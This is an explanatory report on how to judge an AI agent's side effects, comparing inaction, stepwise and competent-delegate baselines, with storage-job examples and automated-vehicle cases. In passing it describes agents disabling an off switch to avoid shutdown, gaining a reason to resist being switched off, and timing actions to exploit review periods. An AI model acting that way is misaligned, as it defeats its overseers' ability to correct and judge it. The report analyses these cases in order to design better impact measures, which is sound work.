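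### When undoing an effect is the right thing to do

Vika argued in 2020 that offsetting is sometimes desirable. An agent going to the store must open the front door to leave the house. It should close the door behind it, because strangers could come in and letting them in isn't part of the errand. But an agent that rescues the vase should not undo the rescue, because an intact vase is the point of the task.

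The inaction baseline gives the right result for the door and for similar cases in a firm. Suppose an agent pauses the nightly backups while it moves some files. If it forgets to restart them, the firm can't restore this week's data, which it could have done if the agent had done nothing. If it restarts them promptly, the firm loses nothing, so the agent gets credit for undoing its own change.

To prevent unwanted offsetting in training, Vika proposes leaving the baseline as it is and changing the task reward. The agent would receive a reward in every state where the vase is intact, instead of a single payment for taking it off the belt. Putting the vase back would then cost it the reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* raises three objections:

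- A reward large enough to protect the result might also lead the agent to ignore harmful side effects of keeping it.
- Some tasks have no clear finished state and earn rewards throughout.
- An agent that goes on earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The paper concludes that offsetting remains unsolved and calls for a new baseline.

These objections are serious for training but less serious for judging an agent afterward, because a judge isn't rewarding the agent as it acts. The judge can also look at what the principal asked for. If the firm told the agent to get the quote extended, and the agent did so but then turned the quote down, it failed at its task, whatever the loss formula gives. But if the extension was the agent's own idea, the instructions don't help the judge.

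Vika's second proposal covers that case. When rewards are rare, the designer can restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. A judge could likewise restart the comparison once the agent has secured the extension. If the agent had done nothing from then on, the quote would have stayed open, so turning it down counts as a loss. This gives a better verdict on the quote, but the result then depends on where the judge restarts the comparison.

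### Starting the comparison at a different time

In the discussion under Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong objected that the stepwise inaction penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent may give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. His argument also applies to whole-episode inaction. For example, suppose a robot must press a blue button and is penalized if pressing a red button becomes easier or harder for it than for a robot that stays put. The robot passes the red button on its way to the blue one, so the penalty rises as it walks. If it can prevent itself from turning towards the red button with little loss of reward, it should do so, even though it never intended to press that button.

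This inconsistency arises because the penalty measures what the robot *could* do, and the robot can change that by limiting its own future actions. The baseline doesn't cause it, since the state that inaction would lead to at each later moment is already fixed when the robot starts. Judging the robot by the principal's options instead, with no penalty for gains, largely removes its incentive to limit itself.

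A judge faces a different inconsistency, because the verdict can change when a job is divided into shorter periods. Suppose one reviewer covers the whole week of the storage example, while at another firm with the same history, one reviewer covers Monday and Tuesday and a second covers the rest. All three use the idle version and look only at which options are open when their period ends.

| Period reviewed | Losses attributed to the agent |
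|---|---|
| Monday to Friday | Snapshot, test environment, log archive |
| Monday to Tuesday night | Snapshot, test environment, server |
| Tuesday night to Friday | None |

The first reviewer blames the agent for the loss of the server, which would still have been running on Tuesday night without the agent because its owner had planned to shut it down on Thursday. The log archive was still intact on Tuesday night, so the first reviewer finds no loss there. The second reviewer starts with the retention rule already in force and doesn't blame the agent for the loss of the archive, which disappears whether or not the agent does anything more. In a single review, the agent is instead blamed for the archive but not the server.

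An agent that knew the dates of the reviews could exploit this by setting its retention rule just before one ended. Restarting the comparison after each success creates the same gap, so Vika recommends projecting the effects of the agent's actions forward at each restart and at the end. The first reviewer would then have found on Tuesday that the archive was due to disappear on Thursday.

Naiff and Goel describe the trade-off for an agent that plans a fixed number of steps and compares its plan with inaction over the same period. Offsetting can occur within that period, and the comparison can miss delayed effects that appear after it. A longer period includes more delayed effects but gives the agent more time to save an option and then destroy it. A longer period also makes the baseline harder to estimate. After two years, a firm without its agent might have hired three people and changed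 suppliers, and nobody could say with much confidence which options it would have.

For a single job, the comparison should start when the principal hands over the task. A later start counts the agent's early actions as part of the baseline, and a much earlier one includes the effects of other jobs. The end point is harder to choose, because a retention rule the agent sets during the job might not take effect until a month after the job ends.

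## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment

A judge who can restart the comparison after one success can also restart it at every action. For each action, the judge asks what the firm would have had if the agent had done nothing at that moment, given everything it had already done. This is the stepwise inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues introduced it to prevent offsetting, such as an agent throwing away a vase after earning the reward for rescuing it.

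In the notation of the inaction baseline, the stepwise version is

$$s^{b}_t = T_{\varnothing}(s_{t-1})$$

where *s*<sub>t−1</sub> is the actual state of the world just before the agent's latest action. The inaction baseline starts from Monday morning and lets *t* steps pass without the agent. The stepwise baseline starts from the latest real state and lets one step pass.

To turn this into a penalty, Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of extra goals *R*<sub>i</sub> and measure how much an action changes its ability to pursue each of them:

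$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \bigl|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

*Q* is the total reward the agent could expect on a goal if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as it could, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Because each action is compared with ∅, an agent that does nothing gets no penalty, whatever happens around it. To reach a verdict, the judge uses the stepwise state as the baseline in the loss formula and calculates a penalty for each action.

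### The case for going step by step

A firm that has lost a database wants to know which command destroyed it, so it can block that command next time. The stepwise baseline gives a figure for each action, whereas the inaction baseline gives only one total for the week.

This baseline also requires less guesswork. A judge can estimate what would have happened if the agent had not run one command on Tuesday afternoon by starting from the recorded state at that time, whereas estimating what a firm would look like after two years without its agent requires inventing two years of history. Vika considers it an advantage that this baseline depends only on the previous state, not on how that state came about.

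The recorded state also includes other people's responses to the agent, which Turner and colleagues wanted the baseline to account for. Suppose a coworker sees the agent deleting old files on Monday and moves her own files to another drive. The comparison for Wednesday then starts with her files on the new drive.

Under the stepwise baseline, each change counts only once, rather than at every later step as under the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the agent receives the penalty for a change at the same time as the reward for it, so reversing the change later does not reduce the penalty.

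The stepwise baseline also corrects the verdict on the extended quote that the agent turned down. The refusal then counts as a loss, and the judge doesn't have to choose where to restart the comparison.

### Where one step is too short

In the storage example, comparing the two states right after each action attributes three losses to the agent. The firm lost the snapshot to Monday's deletion, and it lost the old server and the test environment to two of Tuesday's commands.

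This comparison misses the loss of the log archive. Just after the agent set the retention rule on Tuesday, the archive was intact with or without the rule. By Thursday the wipe was going to happen whatever the agent did, so no action on that day caused it. The comparison also misses the quote, because the agent took no action on it and this baseline never attributes a loss to inaction.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which a one-step comparison badly understates a delayed effect. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps, and its only extra goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at step 1 is worth 1/(1 − γ) to that goal. Doing nothing at step 1 is worth almost as much, γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch at step 2. The penalty for disabling it at step 1 is the difference, which is 1. Comparing with an agent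 that does get shut down would make the penalty 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their default γ of 0.996.

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a projection of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing more. For each action, the judge projects forward from the state after the action and from the state the world would have been in without it, then compares the two projections at a later date. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, an agent that could not look ahead disabled its off switch unless the penalty's weight was above 1. An agent that projected nine steps ahead left the switch alone, and it was the only one of the seven agents to get the best outcome in all five test worlds. The length of the projection made no difference as long as it included the relevant event. For a retention rule that takes effect after a month, a judge would therefore have to look at least a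 month ahead.

If the judge projects to Friday in the storage example, the archive counts as a loss but the server doesn't, because its owner would have shut it down on Thursday.

Krakovna and colleagues object that looking at a single later moment misses whatever happens after it. Their version averages over all later moments and gives the nearer ones more weight. Applied to the reachability of one option *o*, it is

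$$RV_o(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,R\bigl(s^{(t)}_{t+k};\,o\bigr)$$

where *s*<sup>(t)</sup><sub>t+k</sub> is the state *k* steps after *s*<sub>t</sub> if the agent does nothing more. The charge for an action is the fall in this average. The table shows all three ways of comparing, with steps of one day and γ at 0.9 in the last column. It assumes that the snapshot, the test environment and the archive would otherwise have lasted indefinitely.

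| Item | Right after the action | On Friday | All later days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Snapshot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Quote | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Server | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4. Test environment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Log archive | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |

The last column seems to give the fairest charge for the server, since the firm did lose two days' use of it. But the charges depend on γ. At γ = 0.99, the server's charge falls to 0.02 and the archive's rises to 0.98.

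### How the charges add up

With rollouts to Friday, the stepwise baseline gives the same three losses as the inaction baseline did for an idle agent. The following derivation, which is original to this report, shows why.

Assume a world without chance, and fix a date for the verdict that is no earlier than the agent's last action. For one option, let *W*(*s*) be its reachability on that date if the agent does nothing after state *s*. Doing nothing at step *t* and from then on is the same as doing nothing after *s*<sub>t−1</sub>, so the charge for step *t* is

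$$c_t = W(s_{t-1}) - W(s_t)$$

When the judge adds up the charges for all *n* steps, every term in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} c_t = W(s_0) - W(s_n)$$

*W*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) is what the firm would have had if the agent had done nothing from the start, and *W*(*s*<sub>n</sub>) is what it actually has. Their difference is the loss under the inaction baseline, before the loss formula replaces any negative value with zero. The stepwise charges therefore divide the week's loss among the agent's actions without changing the total.

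The sum also solves a problem with reviewing a job in parts. In the last section, two reviewers, one for Monday and Tuesday and one for the rest of the week, got results that didn't match those of a single review of the whole week. If both project to the same Friday, the first finds the snapshot, the test environment and the archive, the second finds nothing, and their combined results match the single review's.

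The objection that the penalty is time-inconsistent doesn't apply to these charges. Stuart Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) attributes the inconsistency to the penalty's search over everything the agent might do later, not to the restart at every step. *W* involves no such search because it assumes that the agent does nothing.

#### What the floor changes

The equality fails if the judge changes negative charges to zero before adding. For example, when the agent rescues a vase from the conveyor belt and then smashes it, *W* starts at 0 because the vase would have broken. The rescue raises *W* to 1, a charge of −1, and the smashing returns it to 0, a charge of 1. These charges add up to 0, but the total is 1 if the negative charge is changed to zero.

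In general, the floored total exceeds the signed total by the sum of the gains the agent produced. The floored total is never smaller than the loss under the inaction baseline, and the two are equal whenever the agent has only made an option harder to use. A judge can compute both the floored and signed totals and look closely at the options where they differ, since the agent improved these at some point.

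#### What chance changes

The sum also depends on holding luck fixed, as with the failed disk in the last section. Otherwise an accident that lowers *W* would be attributed to whatever step the agent was on, even if the agent did nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reach the same conclusion using the example of a person who might walk into a room and knock over a vase. In a simulation, luck can be held fixed by running both versions with the same random seed, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

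### Two backups, deleted in turn

Suppose again that a database has two backup copies and the agent deletes one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. After the first deletion, the firm can still restore the database from the remaining copy, so *W* stays at 1 and the charge is 0. The second deletion takes *W* to 0, so it receives the whole charge. If the agent had deleted the copies in the opposite order, the whole charge would have gone to the deletion that received none here.

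This result has some merit because deleting the last copy of something differs from deleting a spare, and a careful operator would check before doing it. But the first deletion also did harm, because a single accident could then destroy the database. A judge can count that harm by listing "restore the database even if one copy fails" as a separate option, which the firm lost on Monday.

The order matters more when two agents are involved. If one agent deletes the first copy of a database and another deletes the second, the stepwise baseline attributes the entire loss to the second agent. The inaction baseline, applied to each agent separately, attributes the full loss to both, because the firm would still have a copy if either had done nothing, so one lost database is counted twice. The stepwise baseline counts the loss only once, but which agent it is attributed to depends entirely on the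 order of the deletions.

Rollouts can move the charge to the earlier deletion. If the second copy was due to expire on Wednesday anyway, the firm could only have used the first copy to restore the database on Friday. The full charge then falls on Monday's deletion and none on Tuesday's.

### Looking for one decisive step

A growing body of research on agents' failures addresses a similar question, but it tries to find a single step to blame instead of working out how much to blame each step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as a mistaken action that, if replaced with a correct one, would make the failed task succeed. Everything before the action stays the same, and later actions can adjust. If several errors pass this test, the earliest one counts.

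They applied the definition to 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together on questions that need web searches, files and other tools. Three experts labelled the logs, which took each of them between 23 and 31 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then asked language models to identify the responsible agent and the exact step from the logs. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time.

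Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that part of the difficulty came from incomplete logs, which recorded what each agent produced but not what it had been given. By their count, a developer using such logs could not reliably attribute at least 21% of those 184 failures. They collected complete inputs and outputs for 220 failed runs of three systems, and kept the systems available so an investigator could rerun them from any point.

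An investigating agent found the right step in 30.3% of cases when it had the full record and the correct answer to the task, and in 17% without the inputs and the descriptions of the system. Letting the investigating agent rerun the system from a suspected step raised the figure to 33.3%. These results give a practical reason to record what the agent saw before each action, because the stepwise baseline starts its comparison from that state.

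The failures in both datasets are wrong answers and unsolved programming problems, so the figures are little direct evidence about lost options. The models tested include GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and newer ones would probably do better. But even with better models, people would still disagree over which step was decisive. In the first round of labelling by Chen and colleagues, agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the responsible component, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

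Some of that disagreement may come from the question itself. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which can differ from the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure. With the two backups, keeping either copy would have saved the database, so Zhang and colleagues' rule selects Monday's deletion, if deleting a spare copy counts as a mistake at all. Chen and colleagues' rule selects Tuesday's deletion, because the firm could still have recovered until then, which matches the stepwise charge.

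*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) again looks for the earliest step whose error causes the failure. It scores a prediction on whether it picks the exact step and, more loosely, on whether the agent acting at that step is the one responsible. Current methods do much better on the looser score, which is enough for a judge who only has to decide which of several agents is responsible for a loss. The judge needs the exact step to say which command a firm should block.

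All three works attribute a failure to one step, which suits a developer looking for the first thing to fix. When several actions each partly removed an option, a list of charges is more informative. If one command cuts the chance of a successful restore from 1 to 0.6 and a later one cuts it to 0, the stepwise baseline charges them 0.4 and 0.6, while naming a single decisive step would leave one of them out.

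### Running a red light

The most serious objection to the stepwise baseline concerns harm that an agent sets in motion and could still prevent. In Vika's example, an agent has to drive along a straight road to its destination. Once it accelerates, the car keeps its speed unless the agent does something. Further along there is a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing.

A rollout from the start predicts the accident, so the agent is penalized for it when it accelerates, by the same amount whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, doing nothing leads to hitting the pedestrian, so failing to brake adds no penalty. Braking might even add one, because it changes what would otherwise have happened.

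Krakovna and colleagues make the same point in their 2020 paper with a version of the errand to the store in which the wind knocks over a vase if the agent leaves the front door open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Krakovna and most of the same colleagues had recommended the stepwise baseline in the earlier paper, but in the 2020 paper they recommend using inaction from the start of the episode as the baseline.

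Situations like the red light also arise in firms. In the storage example, the agent could have cancelled the retention rule on Wednesday, before the rule deleted anything. Leaving it in place added no penalty, because the agent had already received the full penalty for the archive on Tuesday.

#### Letting credit cancel an earlier charge

Much of this problem comes from how the judge adds up the charges, as the derivation above shows. Let *W* be 1 if the pedestrian will be unharmed and 0 otherwise. Accelerating then carries a charge of 1, braking −1, and driving on 0. If the judge adds the signed charges, the agent that brakes gets 0 and the agent that doesn't gets 1, so the agent that brakes is correctly judged better. If the judge counts negative charges as 0, both agents get 1. If the judge adds absolute differences, as in Turner and colleagues' penalty, the agent that brakes gets 2 and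 looks worse than the one that runs the light, which gets 1.

With signed penalties, the reward for rescuing a vase cancels the penalty for smashing it afterward. In training, signed penalties would also reward an agent for taking the sushi off the conveyor belt, because that keeps open options that would otherwise have closed.

One way to avoid both problems, again not taken from the literature, is to let a credit cancel earlier charges for the same option but never build up in advance. The judge keeps a running balance for each option:

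$$B_t = \max\bigl(0,\; B_{t-1} + c_t\bigr), \qquad B_0 = 0$$

| What the agent does | Charges | Signed total | Floored total | Running balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates, then brakes | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accelerates, then runs the light | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescues the vase, then smashes it | −1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes both backups | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the end of the job, the balance equals the option's best prospect at the start or after any of the agent's steps, minus its remaining prospect. The agent therefore gets credit for closing the door behind it, but not for throwing away something it had saved. The balance can still be too harsh, because an agent that rents a temporary server for a file transfer and gives it up afterwards gets a charge of 1 for doing exactly what it should. To prevent this, the judge has to give no weight to an option that the firm never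 wanted to keep.

#### Blaming the right moment

Under all of these totals, the blame stays on accelerating rather than on failing to brake. This may not matter for compensation, since the same agent did both, but it matters a lot to a developer, who would conclude from the charges that the agent should not have driven off at all.

Chen and colleagues have a rule that gives the more natural answer. They don't treat an error as decisive if a later component is responsible for catching it. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later lets it through. They would attribute the failure to the verifier, because the system could have recovered until the verifier missed the error. By the same rule, the decisive error in the car example is the failure to brake, since accelerating was harmless as long as somebody would stop at the light.

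The rule changes what the judge assumes will happen after the action. A rollout assumes that the agent does nothing more, whereas Chen and colleagues assume that whoever comes next does their job. If the judge defines *W* as the prospects under proper driving from that point on, accelerating leaves those prospects intact, while failing to brake eliminates them. The judge then needs a description of proper driving, which the inaction rollout was meant to make unnecessary.

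### When doing nothing means a crash

Krakovna and colleagues raised another problem in the paper that recommended the stepwise baseline. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the cup holder, so the agent can spill it without being penalized.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes this as a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, because every comparison starts from a moving car. The inaction baseline has this problem only when the agent takes over a car that is already moving. If the car was parked when the agent started, the inaction baseline assumes it stayed parked and the coffee didn't spill.

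Adding up the charges helps in the case of the parked car. Suppose the firm has two options, using the car and drinking the coffee, and each has a reachability of 1 before the agent sets off. Once the car is on the winding road, a rollout ends in a crash and both reachabilities fall to 0, so the charge for setting off is 2. Spilling the coffee then adds no charge. When the agent parks safely, the car's reachability returns to 1 and the agent gets a credit of 1. It would have got a credit of 2 without the spill. The total for the trip is therefore 1, which is the correct loss, although the spill appears in the sum only as a smaller credit for parking.

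If the agent took over while the car was moving, even the total is wrong, because both options were already at 0 and so the coffee is never counted as a loss.

Many agents that run continuously are in this position. Suppose a firm's agent must renew the lease on a cloud environment every hour, and the provider deletes the environment if the lease lapses. At 2:30 the agent wipes a folder that it had no reason to touch. If it had done nothing from then on, the lease would have lapsed at 3:00 and the provider would have deleted the folder along with everything else, so a rollout to the end of the day shows no loss. Comparing the states right after the wipe shows the loss, but then the judge again misses delayed effects.

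Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing this with a better default than doing nothing, such as following the road, but they add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* suggests having experts design a policy known to be safe, which takes time and is not always possible. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy that captures what should normally happen, and comparing the agent with it at every step.

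These proposals are easier to apply to a single verdict than to training, because a judge needs a default for only one job at one firm, and the firm may even have set one by contract. For the cloud environment, the obvious default is to renew the lease on time and leave the folders alone. Compared with that default, the wiped folder counts as a full loss at 2:30. But the judge is then comparing the agent with somebody who competently keeps the environment running, rather than with inaction.

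## Comparing with what a competent human delegate would have done

The firm would have expected anyone in charge of its cloud environment to renew the lease and leave the folders alone. The competent-delegate baseline extends that expectation to a whole job. The judge imagines that on Monday the firm gave the task to a competent person with the agent's authority and information, and asks which options the firm would have had on Friday.

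### The case for it

People who hand over a task want it done with ordinary care. They don't expect everything else to stay the same in the meantime, and they would be annoyed if their delegate did nothing all week. When a firm complains about a lost snapshot, it usually means that a competent administrator wouldn't have deleted it.

Comparing an agent's actions with inaction can count losses that nobody would recognise as losses. Suppose a motorist wants to know which options other drivers have taken from her. If the baseline is that they all left their cars at home, then on every trip they took away her chance to drive at 120 mph on an empty road. It makes more sense to compare her trip with one on which the others drove normally.

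This baseline also excludes losses that come with the task. A competent cook making an omelette would have broken the eggs too, so the judge doesn't have to decide separately whether the task justified breaking them.

Here are the results for the storage example:

| Item | What a competent delegate would have done | Loss on Friday? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Snapshot | Kept it and saved money elsewhere | Yes |
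| 2. Quote | Asked the supplier for an extension | Yes |
| 3. Server | Left it to its owner, who would have shut it down on Thursday | No |
| 4. Test environment | Cancelled it, as the task required | No |
| 5. Log archive | Checked what the retention rule would delete, and exempted the archive | Yes |

The log archive is the least certain of these, because shortening retention periods is a normal way to cut a storage bill. The result depends on the assumption that a careful person would have checked what the rule covered before switching it on. The quote counts as a loss because the firm had given the agent the mailbox for this kind of correspondence, and asking would have taken one email.

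The never-deployed version of the inaction baseline gives the same five answers if the manager who would have stepped in is careful. With the competent-delegate baseline, the judge doesn't need to know that manager's habits, only how people in that line of work usually do the job, which is easier to find out.

### From the principal's expectations to a default policy

Researchers working on impact measures have discussed a similar baseline, which is what the human expected the agent to do. It captures much of what people mean when they say something had an impact on them. But it is still a counterfactual, because somebody has to work out what would have happened if the agent had done as expected. It also requires a lot of information from the human, who may not have had a clear expectation. Even someone surprised by a result may feel they should have seen it coming.

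A firm's expectations are an unreliable basis for a verdict because the firm describes them after it has lost something. The verdict would also depend on how optimistic the firm had been, even if the agent's work were the same. Asking what a competent delegate would have done gives a standard that others can check. The firm's expectations are still useful evidence of what the task included.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give a formal version of this comparison in *Counterfactual harm*. They start from the philosophical view that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They note that this wording suggests a comparison with no action, but they think it more natural to choose a *default* action or policy to suit the question. For the harm from a medicine, the default might be a placebo. For negligent medical decisions, they suggest a standard clinical decision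 policy, which amounts to asking what a competent doctor would have done.

Their definition of the harm caused by action *a* is

$$h(a,x,y)=\int_{y^*} P\bigl(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y\bigr)\,\max\bigl\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\bigr\}$$

Here *x* is the context, *y* is the outcome that occurred, and *ā* is the default action. *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. For each outcome *y*\* that the default might have led to, the judge takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if she would not have been. The judge then averages these amounts, weighting each by the probability of that outcome given everything known about the actual case.

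Suppose the quote was worth 10 units to the firm and is now worth nothing. If there is a 90% chance that a competent delegate would have got the extension, the harm is 0.9 × 10, or 9. The maximum works like the floor in the loss formula. Richens and colleagues count gains separately as benefit, and prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

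The choice of default can reverse a verdict about harm. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient's life but leaves her with a limp. The surgeon did her no harm compared with not operating, but did harm her compared with standard practice if the standard operation would have left her walking normally.

### A hospital and a family choose different defaults

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) also make the default an explicit input. Using a formal theory of actual causation, they define an event as harming a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than a default level of utility. They accept that people may disagree about that level, but regard this as a strength of the definition because it shows what the dispute is about.

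One of their examples is an AI system that examines brain scans for tumours and decides whether to recommend surgery. It is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it sometimes misses a tumour that a surgeon could have removed. One patient dies after it misses such a tumour. Her family and the hospital agree that she would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The family says the system harmed her. The hospital might reply that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

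The hospital has a good argument for using the system, but a weak one about what happened to this patient. If the system always gives the same answer for the same scan, comparing its result with what its own policy would have produced means comparing the result with itself, so the difference is always zero, however bad the mistake. In the same way, a firm's supplier could excuse every snapshot its agent deleted by pointing out that the agent makes fewer mistakes than people do.

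The family's default keeps the comparison informative, but a hospital that reviews only the cases where a human would have done better will collect a long list of harms and overlook the patients whom the system saved and a doctor would have missed. Richens and colleagues' separate figure for benefit is useful here. The family can be right that the system harmed the patient even if the hospital should keep using it.

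### What the judge has to specify

"A competent person" is too vague to settle a verdict. The judge has to specify at least six things about the delegate, and in the storage example each can change the verdict.

| What to specify | How it could change a verdict |
|---|---|
| Skill | An administrator would know that the retention rule covers the log archive, but an office assistant might not |
| Authority | If the delegate may read the mailbox but not reply, the quote lapses anyway |
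| Information | If nothing in the files or mail shows that the firm wants the quote, the delegate may let it go |
| Time | With one afternoon instead of five days, the delegate may never get to the mailbox |
| Tools | If the delegate can phone colleagues, she can learn what the snapshot is for |
| Moment of takeover | A delegate who starts on Wednesday finds the snapshot already gone, but can still cancel the retention rule |

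The delegate should generally have the agent's authority and tools, because the firm chose those. If the agent had no way of contacting the server's owner, comparing it with a delegate who could walk over to his desk would mean blaming the agent for the firm's decision. The delegate should also know whatever a careful person would have looked up, but not how things turned out. An agent that had access to the right file and never opened it is therefore not excused by not knowing what was in it.

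In an example from Beckers and colleagues, an autonomous car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit within eight seconds. Its rules give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take control after an alert, so instead of alerting him the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, Bob and the other driver would both have suffered much worse injuries, so the inaction baseline shows no harm. Bob says that, if alerted, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again. Under the competent-delegate baseline, the judgment would depend on whether a competent driver could have done that in eight seconds.

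### Turning a careful driver into numbers

Regulators of automated vehicles have had to specify these things in detail. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, sets rules for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a publication of the European Commission's research centre, explains that the regulation provides two computer models of a driver to separate preventable situations from unpreventable ones. The automated system must avoid an accident in the preventable ones.

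The first model handles a car cutting in from the next lane as follows:

1. It notices the manoeuvre when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
3. It brakes only if a collision is then less than two seconds away.
4. Its braking reaches full strength, 7.6 metres per second squared, after a further 0.6 seconds.

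At 100 km/h, a car covers about 32 metres in the 1.15 seconds of the second step. The second model estimates whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the danger.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked both models against real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from a project that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers over two years. In each case they removed the driver's evasive action from the record, kept the car at a constant speed and let a model take over. With no evasive action, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

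None of the human drivers crashed. The first model crashed three times, and it braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 cases where it braked, with a median delay of half a second. Its reaction time is fixed, so it couldn't respond faster when the other car cut in quickly. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, once because of a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues think their sample was no better than average drivers and perhaps worse, because two-thirds were under 35. More careful drivers would probably have reacted even earlier, which makes the first model's delays look worse.

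Judging a vehicle against a model driver that reacts too slowly would excuse crashes that a careful driver would have avoided, while using a model that is too cautious would blame the vehicle for crashes that no reasonable person could have prevented. Both models represent the same "competent and careful" driver, and both come from experts who had thought about one narrow task, so we should not expect a first model of a competent office administrator to be more accurate.

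#### Describing behaviour instead

In Britain, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), calls for principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2026 the government published draft principles in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of a careful and competent driver, but people had found it easy to list what one does, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions, so the draft lists behaviours. It sets no numerical target, partly because too few automated vehicles are on British roads to show whether they had met one.

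The consultation paper says that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Much of the evidence about automated vehicles compares them with the average driver. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American insurers' research institute, found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. That is good evidence about the fleet, but it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have avoided a particular crash. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

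A judge could define an administrator in the same way, by a qualification or by the level at which the firm would let someone work unsupervised. Written procedures would then supply the expected behaviours, such as checking what a snapshot contains before deleting it. The regulators haven't settled on one method. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a working paper for a new UN regulation, would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept of a competent and careful driver, with no approach presumed better than the others.

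### When the careful driver takes over

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has its own model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. Waymo's researchers say no such driver exists in the human population. In a 2022 Waymo study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years of driving in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a driver who had to respond to somebody else's sudden move with Waymo's software. In the 16 simulations where an emergency arose, the software prevented 12 collisions and the human model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%.

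A difference of two collisions out of 16 is small, and Waymo had an interest in the result. A more important limitation, which Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the human model takes over only once the emergency has begun. Until then, the comparison uses the software's own driving, including its speed. It therefore measures how well the software reacts to an emergency but not whether it should have got into one.

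This limitation soon mattered in a real collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the vehicle detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

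Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, objected that the comparison starts too late. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that a careful driver would have adjusted to the risk before the girl was visible, because it is normal for a child to step out between cars during school drop-off. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might have taken a different route. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and opened an investigation.

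*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), adds that the speed limit was 25 mph where the vehicle hit the student, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The NTSB had not yet determined the cause of the collision when it published the report in March.

By a rough calculation from Waymo's figures, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 when she stepped out at the same distance. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph therefore takes the same distance as stopping from about 16 mph, because 17² − 6² is 253 and the square root of 253 is 15.9.

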